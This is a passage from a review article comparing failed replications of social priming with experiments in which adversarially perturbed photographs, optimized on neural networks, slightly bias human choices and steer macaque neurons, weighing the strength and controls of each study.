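| Replications with an original author, Mac Giolla and colleagues | 18 | 0.40 |
| Independent replications, Mac Giolla and colleagues | 52 | 0.002 |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the independent replications runs from −0.03 to 0.03, so their average effect was tiny at most. Even if none of the effects existed, about one of the 52 replications should have been significant in the predicted direction by chance. People tend to repeat findings that are famous or that they doubt, so the replications are not a random sample of priming research, and some less famous effect could be real. But the famous findings were the main reason for believing that brief reminders could have large effects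 on behaviour.

One priming claim is that people answer more trivia questions correctly after thinking about professors than after thinking about football hooligans. The original researchers reported a 13 percent difference. *Priming Intelligent Behavior* calls this effect "an elusive phenomenon" in its subtitle.

Defenders of priming attribute such failures to moderators, which are conditions that make an effect larger or smaller. A word may have different associations in another country or decade, and an experimenter may have to create the right setting. On this view, a failed replication could simply mean that the new team unknowingly changed something important. Some defenders also give more weight to conceptual replications, which test the same idea with a different method. *Social Priming Improves Cognitive Control in Elderly Adults* cites a list of these as successful replications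 of both the walking and the professor experiments.

Context can matter, as the thirst experiments suggest. But if researchers can't name the necessary conditions in advance, they can explain away any failure, and the theory no longer predicts when priming will occur. Researchers can also count conceptual replications selectively, by deciding that a failed one used an unsuitable method and leaving it unpublished. Daniel Simons, whose argument Mac Giolla and colleagues follow, accepts that the original team can provide the first evidence for an effect, but thinks only independent teams can verify it. The difference between original and independent teams' results could reflect special skill, but it could also come from experimenters' expectations or flexible analysis.

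A related dispute concerns goal priming at work, where employees or students see a picture or word associated with achievement. *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship* reports an average effect size of 0.44 across 43 effects. The three studies added in the update were laboratory experiments that measured outcomes within a few minutes of the prime, so they don't show whether the effect would last through a working day. Researchers have also tested goal priming in real workplaces, but *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* raises the two problems named in its title, which also undermined the earlier literature.

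### Testing the same person many times

Priming researchers also reply that the failed experiments used an inefficient design. In the walking experiment, each person reads one set of words and walks down the corridor once. People's walking speeds differ greatly, which can hide a small effect. Masked priming experiments use a within-person design, in which each participant responds after many primes of both kinds, so researchers can compare people with themselves.

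Payne, Brown-Iannuzzi and Loersch (2016), in *Replicable effects of primes on human behavior*, applied this design to a gambling game. On each trial, participants saw a priming word and then chose whether to bet or pass. In six experiments, words related to betting or passing influenced the choice, mainly when it was unclear which option was better. The primes were visible in three experiments and masked in the other three. Mac Giolla and colleagues left out within-person studies, mostly because published reports lacked the figures needed to calculate a comparable effect size, so their results don't count against this finding.

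The gambling experiments are better evidence than the walking experiment that primes can affect decisions. They are also more like the number task. The prime is closely related to one of two available responses, the response follows almost at once, and the influence is greatest when people have little reason to prefer either option. This kind of immediate effect has held up best. Independent teams have also tested the claim that a few visible words can change unrelated behaviour minutes later, and they failed to replicate it. Researchers have tested hidden brand names and lasting subliminal memories far less thoroughly, so it is still uncertain whether those effects exist.

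## Adversarial images shown briefly and masked

Elsayed and colleagues ran the first experiment to find that adversarial images can influence people. They showed participants a photograph for about a fifteenth of a second, followed it with flashes of noise, and then, as in the gambling game, measured an immediate choice between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog".

### Perturbations that a human eye could pick up

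The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and formed three pairs of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. The researchers removed photographs whose category could be guessed from colour or brightness. For example, almost all the photographs with large green lawns showed dogs, so a participant could have answered "dog" just from seeing green.

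The researchers put a simulated retina in front of each of the ten networks they used for the optimization. People see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, while a network receives the whole picture equally sharp, so the optimization could otherwise have relied on fine detail near the edges that no participant could see. The simulated retina blurred the picture increasingly towards the edges, based on measurements of macaque vision and the participants' distance from the screen. In the main condition, the researchers kept only the altered pictures that fooled all ten networks.

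The simulated retina may not have been necessary. Elsayed and colleagues suspected that it mattered because a test picture of a cat, perturbed towards "dog", looked less like a dog when they left the retina out. Veerabadran and colleagues later did not detect a reliably strong increase in the effect on people when they added one.

Thirty-eight people sat 61 cm from the screen in a dimly lit room. In each trial, a cross appeared for half a second to a second, then the photograph for 63 ms, or 71 ms in some sessions. Ten patterns of random noise followed, each lasting 20 ms. Participants then had more than two seconds to press one of two buttons. Each person completed between 140 and 950 trials.

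People with unlimited time rarely mistake a cat for a dog, so a weak influence would hardly change their answers. With a short exposure, they make some mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so a small increase is easier to detect. A short exposure also makes human vision more comparable to the networks, which were all feedforward. The slides for a talk on the experiment, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Human* (2018), list brief exposure and backward masking as ways to reduce feedback in the brain. Vision researchers commonly use masks for this purpose, according to *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition*.

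The researchers made the perturbations large enough to notice so that they would be more likely to work on people. The experiment therefore tested whether visible noise can bias a hurried judgement. It did not test whether an unseen stimulus can do so.

### Four kinds of picture

Photographs with no perturbation showed how often people make mistakes at this speed. Others had a perturbation with an ε of 32 that pushed the networks towards the wrong answer of the pair, such as "dog" for a cat. If people made more mistakes with these than with the clean photographs, the perturbation must have had some effect, but it might only have made the photographs harder to recognise, as any noise can.

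To check this, the researchers also showed people images with the perturbations flipped upside down, which had almost never fooled the networks. If people make more mistakes with the upright version, the amount of noise cannot be the reason, but alignment could be, because the flipped version no longer lines up with the object.

The upright version could therefore still do more damage by falling on the parts of the picture that matter, such as the outline of an ear. To deal with this, the researchers added a "false" condition, in which neither answer was right. They perturbed photographs of other things, such as an aeroplane, towards either "cat" or "dog", with a slightly larger ε of 40. Participants still had to choose one of the two. Damage to a picture of an aeroplane gives nobody a reason to prefer "dog" to "cat". The researchers pushed equal numbers of pictures towards each answer, so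 a participant who always pressed "dog" would match the perturbation half the time. A match rate above half would mean that the perturbations had pushed people towards a particular answer.

### What people chose

In the false condition, participants chose the answer favoured by the perturbation significantly more than half the time in all three groups. The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes, weaker for cats and dogs, and weakest for vegetables. Participants also answered fastest for spiders and snakes and slowest for vegetables. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people were more confident when the perturbation worked better. With only three groups, the two orders would match by chance one time in six, so the match alone is weak evidence.

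The researchers also divided the responses into thirds by speed. The bias was significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly. This could again reflect confidence, since people who are unsure of what they saw tend to hesitate. Or the influence may fade while people think, even though the picture is already gone. However, finding a significant bias only in the fast responses doesn't establish that the bias differed between fast and slow ones.

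When the right answer was available, people were less accurate with the upright perturbation than with the clean picture or the flipped perturbation. The difference from the flipped version was significant for pets and vegetables (p < 0.001) but borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05), the group with the strongest bias in the false condition.

| Choice | Participants | Less accurate than with clean pictures | Less accurate than with flipped perturbations |
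|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

About two thirds of the participants (61 of 91) did worse with the upright version of the perturbation than with the flipped one. If the direction made no difference, about half the participants in each group would have done worse with the upright version. The result is consistent with a small average effect, since each person's accuracy also varies by chance.

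The researchers inspected the altered pictures and found that the optimization had broken up some edges and strengthened others, changed textures, and used dark areas, where a small change is easier to see. They did not run controlled experiments to test which of these changes affected people.

Four of the six people who briefly saw one perturbed photograph of a spider answered "snake". None of the 13 people who answered an email survey, and could look at the photograph for as long as they liked, made this mistake. The researchers concluded in their slides that the effect on people "mostly vanishes" with long viewing, and they suggested two explanations. Feedback in the brain may protect people who have time to look, or these people may be just as vulnerable, but to images that researchers cannot find using feedforward networks. A single picture, chosen because it had often fooled people,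 is little evidence for either explanation.

An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Elsayed and colleagues objected that cats and dogs look alike at a glance, so people might have confused them even without the perturbation. That would explain mistakes with clean pictures, but not why upright perturbations caused more mistakes than flipped ones, or why people followed the perturbation when the picture showed neither animal. However, a perturbation might have much less effect if people had to choose between two things that look very different. The reviewer also doubted that the findings were of much practical use, since people usually have time to look. Elsayed and colleagues warned that someone might alter a photograph of a politician to make them seem less trustworthy, but they had tested only animals and vegetables.

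### The 2023 reanalysis

Veerabadran and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, reported the comparison between upright and flipped perturbations again in 2023 as their first experiment. Across the three groups, the upright perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval). The middle of this range is about one extra mistake in every 15 pictures. The effect on networks was far larger. The attacks had succeeded at least 57 percent of the time even on the two networks not used in the optimization.

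The published effect size for people, a d of 0.66, is not directly comparable with the average of 0.80 for masked priming in categorization tasks, which is relative to how much the effect varies between people. The same calculation for the adversarial images uses the published test statistic, t, which is the average difference divided by its standard error:

d = t / √n = 4.463 / √91 = 0.47.

The 91 results also came from only 38 people, most of whom did the task with more than one pair of categories. Results from the same person tend to be similar, so treating them as independent can make an effect look more certain than it is.

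Veerabadran and colleagues had their own doubts about the experiment, partly because its perturbations were larger than machine-learning researchers normally use. Participants also had only two answers to choose from, so they couldn't report that a perturbed cat looked like some third thing, or just like a poor picture of a cat. The false condition partly answers this second concern, because the perturbations in that condition influenced which of two wrong answers people chose. But it doesn't show that the extra mistakes on pictures of cats and dogs had the same cause.

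The upright perturbation may also have covered or broken up the features people needed to tell the two animals apart. The flipped version would have missed those features, so it does not fully control for this damage. To test this, the researchers had 50 people online choose between "cat" and "dog" without a time limit. Participants were wrong on 13.5 percent of the pictures with upright perturbations and 8.9 percent of those with flipped ones. Since they made more mistakes with the upright perturbations even with unlimited time, those perturbations may have made some of the animals hard to identify.

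The extra errors without a time limit, 4.6 percentage points, fall within the range found with brief exposure, and the effect size of 0.45 is almost the same as the recalculated 0.47. The two results are only roughly comparable, because they come from different participants and settings and the brief-exposure result includes spiders and vegetables. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the claim that the effect mostly vanishes when people have time. Either the perturbations damaged the pictures, in which case some of the original effect probably came from damage too, or they can bias people even without time pressure. Veerabadran and colleagues designed their other experiments, which used smaller perturbations and no time limit, to distinguish between these explanations.

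The 2023 paper therefore adds an estimate and a control to the 2018 result but doesn't replicate it, because it uses the same brief-exposure data. The participants all came from the researchers' own institute, although none were involved in the team's projects. No independent team appears to have published a repeat of the experiment. A repeat would be useful because independent teams that repeated behavioural priming experiments found almost no effect on average, although the adversarial experiment tested each person hundreds of times and had stronger controls than the walking experiment.

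### Were people just making educated guesses?

In a forced choice, people can seem to recognise something when they are only picking the less implausible answer. Psychologists argued over whether this happens with "fooling images", which are abstract patterns or noise that a network confidently labels as an object. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people 48 such patterns and asked which of two labels a machine had given each one. One label was the network's and the other was chosen at random from the rest of the set. People picked the network's label 74 percent of the time.

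A yellow-orange blob that a network labels a bagel looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel, so people could have relied on colour alone. Zhou and Firestone therefore ran a version in which the alternative was the network's second choice, such as "pretzel" for the blob. They also had people choose among all 48 labels, and reported that 88 percent of these participants agreed with the network more often than chance. When the question was simply "What is this?", 90 percent did.

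Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed these data and found much less agreement than the percentages suggest. Someone guessing at random among 48 labels would match the network on one picture out of 48 on average. Zhou and Firestone had counted as agreeing everyone who matched it on two or more pictures, plus half of those who matched it on exactly one. By this method, about 45 percent of people guessing at random would count as agreeing with the network. The average participant matched it on only 10 percent of the pictures, and none of the 335 participants did so on half of them. Agreement also varied widely between pictures. One pattern labelled as a chain-link fence looked like one, while 21 of the 48 pictures drew no more agreement than chance.

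Dujmović and colleagues argued that people were making educated guesses from superficial features, and ran five experiments to test this:

- For ten of the patterns, they offered four labels that all suited the picture's obvious features. A glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano could also be a lighter, a missile or a table lamp. Agreement was 28.5 percent, barely above the 25 percent expected by chance, compared with 49.8 percent when the other labels were random.
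- They replaced the patterns with others that the network had labelled just as confidently. Agreement was well above chance for the patterns that people had rated most like the object, and below chance for those rated least like it.
- They tested different types of fooling image. Agreement was at chance for noise patterns that a network had labelled as handwritten digits.
- They generated their own noise patterns to fool networks trained on ImageNet. People did no better than chance on any of them.
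- They selected 20 patterns that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. Agreement was above chance with random alternatives but slightly below it with well-matched ones.

The last experiment bears on the idea that images that fool many networks are more likely to affect people. Its patterns fooled nearly all the networks, yet people did not reliably prefer the networks' labels. But Dujmović and colleagues had chosen the alternative labels to be as tempting as possible, so people were unlikely to agree with the networks even if both respond to some of the same features.

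All five experiments used abstract patterns, so they are only indirect evidence about perturbed photographs. Zhou and Firestone also tested some altered photographs, but these had a visible patch of noise in one corner. People chose the network's label over a random one about 73 percent of the time, but they were guessing the network's answer rather than saying what they saw, and the patch sometimes looked like a small version of the object the label named. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the well-known panda picture, where tiny changes cover the whole image.

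The objection applies most clearly to the false condition. A participant who saw an aeroplane with a strange texture knew that neither answer was right, and had about two seconds to decide which the texture suited better. Crude features would often be enough to choose between a spider and a snake, since one has thin legs and the other a long body. That may be why the bias was strongest for this pair. Crude features are less helpful for choosing between a cat and a dog, because a furry texture suits both. The bias for that pair therefore suggests that the perturbations contained something more specific, although people could have used that to guess as well.

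Guessing explains people's mistakes less convincingly when the right answer was available. Someone who sees a cat has no reason to answer "dog" because of a texture. A guess would matter only when the person had barely made out the animal, which probably happened on some trials, given the short exposure. Dujmović and colleagues accept that the 2018 perturbations affected people's choices, but they stress that the effect was small, with human accuracy falling by less than 10 percent, and consider it consistent with people using superficial features.

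People still disagree about whether the perturbations changed what participants saw or only how they answered when unsure. The researchers recorded only choices and response times, which can't distinguish between the two. They could have asked participants after each trial how clearly they had seen the animal and whether anything about the picture had influenced their answer. Because they didn't, the experiment also doesn't show that participants were unaware of the influence.

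## Adversarial images shown without a mask

Elsayed and colleagues relied on brief exposures and large perturbations to reveal a weak influence. Veerabadran and colleagues later needed neither, because they asked participants a question that they couldn't answer from the obvious content of the photograph.

### Choosing between two versions of a photograph

Participants saw two almost identical versions of one photograph, such as an omelette, and chose the one that looked more like a cat. Nothing about the omelette itself made either version a better answer, so even a slight influence from the perturbation could decide the choice. Both pictures stayed on the screen until the participant pressed a key.

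The researchers optimized the perturbations on six networks, with an ε of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Because people took part online, their screens and viewing distances varied, so the researchers randomly rotated, shrank and shifted the picture at each optimization step. This favoured perturbations that still worked on the networks after such changes. Each participant made 96 of these choices, plus eight easy ones to check whether they were paying attention.

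Experiments 2, 3 and 4 used different pairs of pictures. The last column shows how far people's rate of agreement with the networks was above 50 percent, averaged over all values of ε.

| Experiment | Participants | The two versions, if the question is about cats | Bias, in percentage points (95 percent confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 389 | A cat made more cat-like and the same cat made less cat-like, as judged by the networks | 3 to 5 |
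| 3 | 396 | Another object pushed towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored left to right | 5 to 7 |
| 4 | 389 | Another object pushed towards "cat", and the same object pushed towards "truck" | 5 to 7 |

The bias appeared for every category, though its strength varied. It grew with ε but was present even at an ε of 2. In Experiment 4, people followed these smallest perturbations on 52 percent of trials, while a network not used to make them did so on 85.3 percent. By the formula for choices between two pictures, these rates correspond to a d′ of 0.07 for people and 1.48 for the network.

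If each person's 96 choices were split evenly among the four values of ε, the average participant chose in line with the smallest perturbations on about 12.5 of 24 trials. Guessing would give 12. The researchers could detect a difference of half a choice only because so many people took part. The average score was 0.18 standard deviations above chance. If scores follow a bell curve, about 57 percent of people would choose in line with the perturbations more than half the time.

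Some participants probably weren't looking carefully, and their random answers would pull the average towards 50 percent. But this can't explain much of the gap between people and networks. Even if one choice in ten was random, people would have followed the perturbation on only 52.2 percent of the other choices.

### What the controls exclude

In Experiment 2, participants judged which of two cat pictures looked more like a cat. This was the most natural question because people can sensibly answer it. However, a perturbation might make a cat more recognizable just by sharpening the picture, or less recognizable by blurring it.

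In Experiment 3, both versions contained the same perturbation, so they had the same amount of noise. The mirrored version is a stricter control than the upside-down one from 2018, because the left and right halves of a photograph tend to resemble each other more than the top and bottom do. People might still have picked whichever picture looked more distorted, since noise can be more noticeable in one position than in another. The unmirrored versions looked more distorted in a separate test, but the researchers found that this did not explain people's choices.

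Experiment 4 had the strongest control. People judged the same type of pair throughout, but in some blocks of trials they chose the more cat-like picture and in others the more truck-like one. Someone who always picked the sharper or more distorted picture would agree with the networks on one question and disagree on the other, averaging 50 percent agreement. A general preference for one of the pictures therefore can't explain the bias. The drawback is that the questions are odd, and participants may have understood them in different ways.

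None of the controls rules out educated guessing. The researchers told participants to use their own judgement, but also said they would compare the answers with a machine's. A person who noticed a straight edge in one omelette and a furry texture in the other could guess which was meant to be the truck even if neither looked like one. Such guessing is less plausible at an ε of 2, where there is little to notice, but it remains possible because the experiment recorded only choices.

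The design also made the perturbations unusually likely to have an effect. When participants had to say what a single picture showed, they made few mistakes even at an ε of 16. The perturbations affected their choices when the photograph's main content was irrelevant and they could compare two versions. Someone looking at a picture in a newspaper sees only one version and has no reason to judge how cat-like it is.

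Whether people would notice such perturbations depends on more than ε. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people who were told to look for altered pictures correctly identified 42 percent of them at an ε of 16 and 27.4 percent at an ε of 8. In a second test, which compared several ways of generating perturbations at an ε of 16, people picked out 84 percent of the pictures made with the most noticeable method and about 30 percent of those made with the two least noticeable. Veerabadran and colleagues used a different method, so these figures are only a rough guide to how noticeable their perturbations were.

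### Which networks' perturbations work best on people

Experiment 5 compared two kinds of network. Convolutional networks analyse small patches of a picture and gradually combine the results, while self-attention networks can relate distant parts directly. The researchers used each kind to push the same photograph towards the same category, with an ε of 16, and asked 396 people which version looked more like that category. Participants chose the self-attention version 60 to 63 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval).

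The self-attention perturbations contained more edges, often along the outlines of objects in the photograph, and the network that produced them relied slightly more on shape. People tended to choose the picture whose perturbation had stronger edges, although the correlation was only 0.16. These results suggest that perturbations affect people more when the perturbations alter shapes.

The advantage looked smaller when the researchers repeated Experiment 4 with perturbations from each kind of network separately. People followed the self-attention perturbations on 52.5 percent of trials and the convolutional ones on 51.5 percent, and the difference was not significant. Experiment 5 had no second question to cancel out a general preference, so some people may have chosen the picture with clearer structure regardless of the category they were asked to judge.

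### Two differences from priming

Veerabadran and colleagues name two differences between their finding and most priming research. One is that people may take an adversarial perturbation for noise, whereas a participant who reads "wrinkles" in a scrambled sentence understands the word.

The other difference, which they consider more important, is that a network can automatically generate a picture aimed at a specific effect. Priming researchers also aim for specific effects, but they choose their words by hand, from intuition or surveys. An algorithm can search a vast number of possible changes to each photograph and produce a new perturbation for it.

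The search finds images that affect a network, though, and these influence people only as far as the effect transfers. At an ε of 2, most of the effect did not transfer. More of it should transfer from a network that responds more like a person.

### Perturbations from robust networks

Robust networks are candidates for this because their training makes them less sensitive to the faint patterns that can change an ordinary network's answer. Changing a robust network's answer usually requires altering features that people can also see.

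In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared perturbations from one ordinary network and three robust ones with the same basic design. They recruited 119 people online. Each picture appeared for 200 ms without a mask, followed by 200 ms of blank screen. Participants then had unlimited time to choose one of nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect.

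The researchers limited the perturbations to an ℓ2 norm of at most 30, on images with colour values from 0 to 1. In one experiment, they tried to make people give any wrong answer. When the perturbations came from the most effective robust network and were the maximum size, about 90 percent of people's answers no longer matched the original photograph. Perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect. Changing the viewing time between 100 and 800 ms made little difference, so the effect did not depend on brief viewing.

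The other experiment tested whether perturbations could make people choose a particular wrong category. With the robust network's perturbations, people chose the intended category about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 11 percent expected from random guessing. The ordinary network's perturbations again had no such effect. Blending in part of a real photograph from the intended category, with the same limit on how much the image could change, didn't work either. The robust network's perturbations must therefore have been much more effective for their size than simple blending.

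The method also worked on pictures from outside the original collection. When the researchers started from photographs found on the internet and social media, people chose the intended category 55 percent of the time. When they started from pure noise, people chose it 70 percent of the time, though the pictures for some categories were not convincing.

The failure of the ordinary network is compatible with the experiments with pairs of pictures, where perturbations from ordinary networks did influence people, because people had to answer different questions. A bias of a few percentage points between two versions of an omelette is much too weak to make someone call a dog a fish, and Veerabadran and colleagues also found few mistakes when people had to name what a single picture showed. Another difference is that they had optimized on six networks at once, which helps transfer.

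### Are these pictures still only subtly changed?

Gaziv and colleagues call the perturbations small because random noise of the same size hardly affects what people recognize. By their estimate, the typical distance between two unrelated photographs is about 130 on the same scale, and the largest possible distance is 388. A budget of 30 is therefore about 23 percent of the typical distance.

The budget can be converted to the scale used for ε. Each picture has 150,528 colour values. If a perturbation with a budget of 30 changes them all equally, the change in each is

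255 × 30 / √150,528 ≈ 20.

This is ten times the smallest perturbation in the experiments with pairs, somewhat more than the largest (a limit of 16), and less than the 32 used with brief exposures. But an optimization can concentrate in one place most of the change that an ℓ2 limit allows, to draw a beak or remove an ear.

The size of the change in pixels is a poor measure of how much the picture's content has changed. If a photograph of a dog now contains a recognizable bird, people who answer "bird" are describing the picture correctly. Gaziv and colleagues count this as an error because they compare the answer with the original photograph, which the participants never saw. This interpretation fits the finding that longer viewing doesn't weaken the effect, since people who look longer would still see a bird that is really in the picture.

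The change to these pictures is therefore subtle only in that its total size is small. The viewer sees and understands the new content but may not know that someone added it, as with an ordinary retouched photograph. The participants weren't asked whether the pictures looked altered, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would have become suspicious. At an ε of 2, by contrast, the photograph's content stays the same, and very few of people's answers change.

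### Steering neurons in macaques

A perturbation might also change brain activity without changing what a viewer reports seeing. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tested how precisely they could control such activity in three macaques. They recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, the last main stage of the visual pathway that recognizes objects. Each experiment used about ten recording sites, and the electrode at each site usually picked up signals from several neurons.

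On the first day of the experiments, the monkeys saw more than 10,000 photographs while the researchers recorded their neurons' responses. Overnight, the researchers fitted a robust network to these responses to predict how each recording site would respond to a new picture. They then chose a target direction, meaning a pattern of changes across the sites, such as more activity at one site and no change at the others. They used optimization to search for image perturbations that would produce this pattern in the network's predictions. On the second day, the monkeys saw new photographs with and without the perturbations.

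The researchers measured changes in standard deviations of each site's normal responses to photographs. About four standard deviations cover nearly all of a site's normal range. On average, activity shifted by 2.7 standard deviations in the target direction, and by less than half as much in unwanted directions. One site that normally produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second averaged 514 when the monkey saw perturbed pictures.

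The average may somewhat overstate the effect, because in three of the four experiments behind it, eight of the ten directions tested in each were those the researchers' network predicted would be easiest. The network predicted larger shifts than the neurons showed, but it predicted fairly well which directions would be easier than others.

Each photograph needed its own perturbation. When the researchers looked for a single pattern that would work on any picture, the network predicted no useful effect on average, so they did not test this approach on the monkeys. Glasses with a fixed tint or pattern would therefore probably not work. In a test that imitated natural viewing, the monkeys saw sequences of eight close-ups from the same scene, each for about 180 ms, as if their eyes were moving across it. The average shift was 2.9 standard deviations, but the researchers had prepared a separate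 perturbation for every close-up in advance. To do this for someone looking around freely, a system would have to predict or capture each view and alter it almost immediately.

Gaziv and colleagues describe the perturbations as nearly imperceptible, but they judged this by looking at the pictures, not by running a visibility test. The study shows that researchers can use pictures to control selected neurons. It doesn't show that this control changes an animal's decisions, because they didn't measure what the monkeys perceived or did. A large change at ten sites might have little effect on behaviour, since the inferior temporal cortex has roughly 10 million neurons. The method also relied on implanted electrodes to fit the network to each animal.

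Work from 2025 and 2026 by a group led by Jacob Prince also suggests that robust networks are better for designing pictures that control neurons. In *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons*, an ordinary and a robust version of the same network predicted a monkey's neural responses to photographs about equally well, but pictures designed with the robust version controlled the neurons much more precisely. *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025), an abstract from the same project, reports correlations above 0.8 between intended and actual activity for certain recording channels. Pictures designed with robust networks looked more "shape-like", while those designed with ordinary networks looked more "texture-like".

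*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* summarises the group's broader comparison of networks. The networks that failed to control neurons tended to produce very fine patterns, which had less effect. This fits the evidence from Experiment 5 that people respond more to changes in edges and shapes. Some of these networks could still predict which pictures made with other networks would work, so a network's success at predicting the brain is a poor guide to whether it can generate pictures that influence the brain.

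### Pictures made for one person

In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted networks to individual people using only their answers, whereas the monkey experiments fitted a network to one animal's neurons. The researchers generated ambiguous handwritten digits, such as one that could be a 3 or a 7, and collected 116,715 judgements of them from 246 people. A network trained on everyone's answers predicted people's choices about 20 percentage points better than one trained only on ordinary digits. Further training on a single person's answers added about 5 points and improved predictions for 241 of the 246 people.

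The researchers then tested whether they could use these differences to make two people disagree. Eighteen people each judged about 500 digits in the laboratory. For each pair of participants, the researchers fitted one network to each person and generated new digits that one network classified as, say, a 3 and the other as a 7. If the networks had captured how the two people differed, the first person should see a 3 and the second a 7.

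The new digits made the two people split between the intended answers about 3 percentage points more often than the first-round digits did. Among these splits, the share in which each person gave the answer intended for them rose by about 12 points. Tailoring therefore helped more with predicting who would give which answer than with making the two people disagree.

These digits were ambiguous from the start, so a small difference between two people could lead them to different answers. They were also new images rather than slightly altered photographs. The experiment shows that a few hundred answers contain some usable information about how a person sees, but not that tailoring could make a person misread a clear picture.

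### Where robust networks and people disagree

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robust networks see much as people do, as the successes with these networks could suggest. For pairs of networks from a set of four, they used an image generator to search for pictures that the two networks confidently put in different categories, such as "lion" and "race car". They made 1,008 such pictures. Sixty people then chose between the two categories without a time limit, and ten people judged each picture.

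Each network's answers matched people's choices between 48.6 and 51.3 percent of the time, which is about chance. The majority answer of the other nine people matched a given person's choice between 85.0 and 86.8 percent of the time, so the pictures were clear enough for people to mostly agree. Even when all ten people agreed, the networks did no better than chance.

The design partly explains these figures. The two networks always gave opposite answers, so a person who agreed with one disagreed with the other, and the average across the four networks had to be 50 percent. But one network could have done much better than the rest. Reznik and colleagues showed in a simulation that a network that captured the average person's judgements would have matched people's choices on these pictures about 86 percent of the time, far more often than any of the four did.

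A fairer estimate of the usual gap between networks and people comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3 percent of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. Networks that were harder to fool did not agree with people noticeably more often.

*Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) used a different kind of test and also found that people and networks place the boundary between categories differently. Both classified pictures that ranged from a duck to a rabbit. People switched answers closer to the middle of the range, while most networks leaned towards "rabbit". The networks also generally switched more abruptly.

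These findings are compatible with the success of robust perturbations. A perturbation only has to push people in the same direction as the network to influence them, even if they draw the line between dog and bird elsewhere. Robust training also controls a network's outputs only for pictures close to ordinary photographs. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo stayed fairly close to their starting photographs, whereas Reznik and colleagues let the generator produce pictures that were not close to any photograph.

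But the chance-level results show that even robust networks have peculiarities that a search can exploit, so someone who optimizes a picture on a robust network still needs to test it on people. Reznik and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion that each person might have peculiar weaknesses too, which would be hard to find, but their experiment can't test this. Wei and colleagues took an early step towards such a test by fitting networks to individuals, but so far only with ambiguous digits.

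## How the two kinds of experiment compare

Priming researchers and adversarial researchers both look for a small bias in people's responses, but their experiments differ in what might escape notice, how long it stays on the screen, and how soon people respond. The table compares five kinds of experiment: masked words and numbers, such as those Greenwald and colleagues used; hidden brand names; the old-age words that Doyen and colleagues tested again in Brussels; the brief photographs of Elsayed and colleagues; and the paired photographs of Veerabadran and colleagues.

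| | Masked words and numbers | Hidden brand names | Old-age words | Brief adversarial photographs | Paired adversarial photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What may go unnoticed | The prime | The brand name | The influence of the words | The meaning of the perturbation, or its influence | The perturbation, its meaning or its influence |
| Awareness measured? | Yes, often with short tests | Yes, sometimes only in a separate group | Yes, with questions afterwards | No | No, but a separate test measured visible distortion |
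| Exposure | About 17–50 ms, masked | About 10–23 ms, repeated | No time limit | 63 or 71 ms, then a mask | Until the person answers |
| What is optimized | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Each perturbation, on ten networks | Each perturbation, on six networks |
| Response | Speed or accuracy of a keypress | Choice of a product | Walking speed | Choice between two categories | Choice between two pictures |
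| Delay to the response | About half a second | Usually minutes at most | Minutes | Up to about 2.5 seconds | None, as the pictures stay in view |
| Independent replication | Yes for the priming, disputed for the lack of awareness | Mixed, mostly small studies | Failed | None known | None known |

The trials with briefly shown photographs are the most similar to priming trials. A cat perturbed towards "dog" resembles an incongruent trial, because one button is correct for the animal and the perturbation favours the other. The response times fit this comparison. In all three groups of pictures, people took longer to answer when the perturbation was upright than when it was flipped or absent, although only two of these differences were statistically significant. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the competing features made people less confident.

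### Is an adversarial perturbation subliminal?

The perturbations in the 2018 experiment were not subliminal in the usual sense, because Elsayed and colleagues made them large enough to notice.

It is less obvious whether people see a perturbation with an ε of 2. A prime is a separate stimulus that the experimenter can present or leave out, so it makes sense to ask whether a person saw it. A perturbation is only a difference between two versions of a picture. Someone who looks at only the altered version sees the altered pixels along with all the others, but may have no way of knowing that they were altered. Someone who has both versions can compare them, so the same perturbation could go unnoticed in a newspaper but be detectable in an experiment that shows both.

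People might also notice a perturbation without realizing that it affects them. In 2016 John Bargh, who led the original walking experiment, published an article on the difference between awareness of a prime and awareness of its influence. Veerabadran and colleagues cite it when they compare their finding with priming. According to *Smelly primes*, an article on smells as primes, cognitive psychologists usually call a person unaware of a stimulus if it was too weak or brief to perceive, while for social psychologists it is enough that the person doesn't know how the stimulus affected them. The commentary *Definitely maybe* defends the social psychologists' broader approach. It argues that hidden stimuli are involved in only some of the things people do without awareness, and that studying only those cases would be like studying memory only by having people memorize lists.

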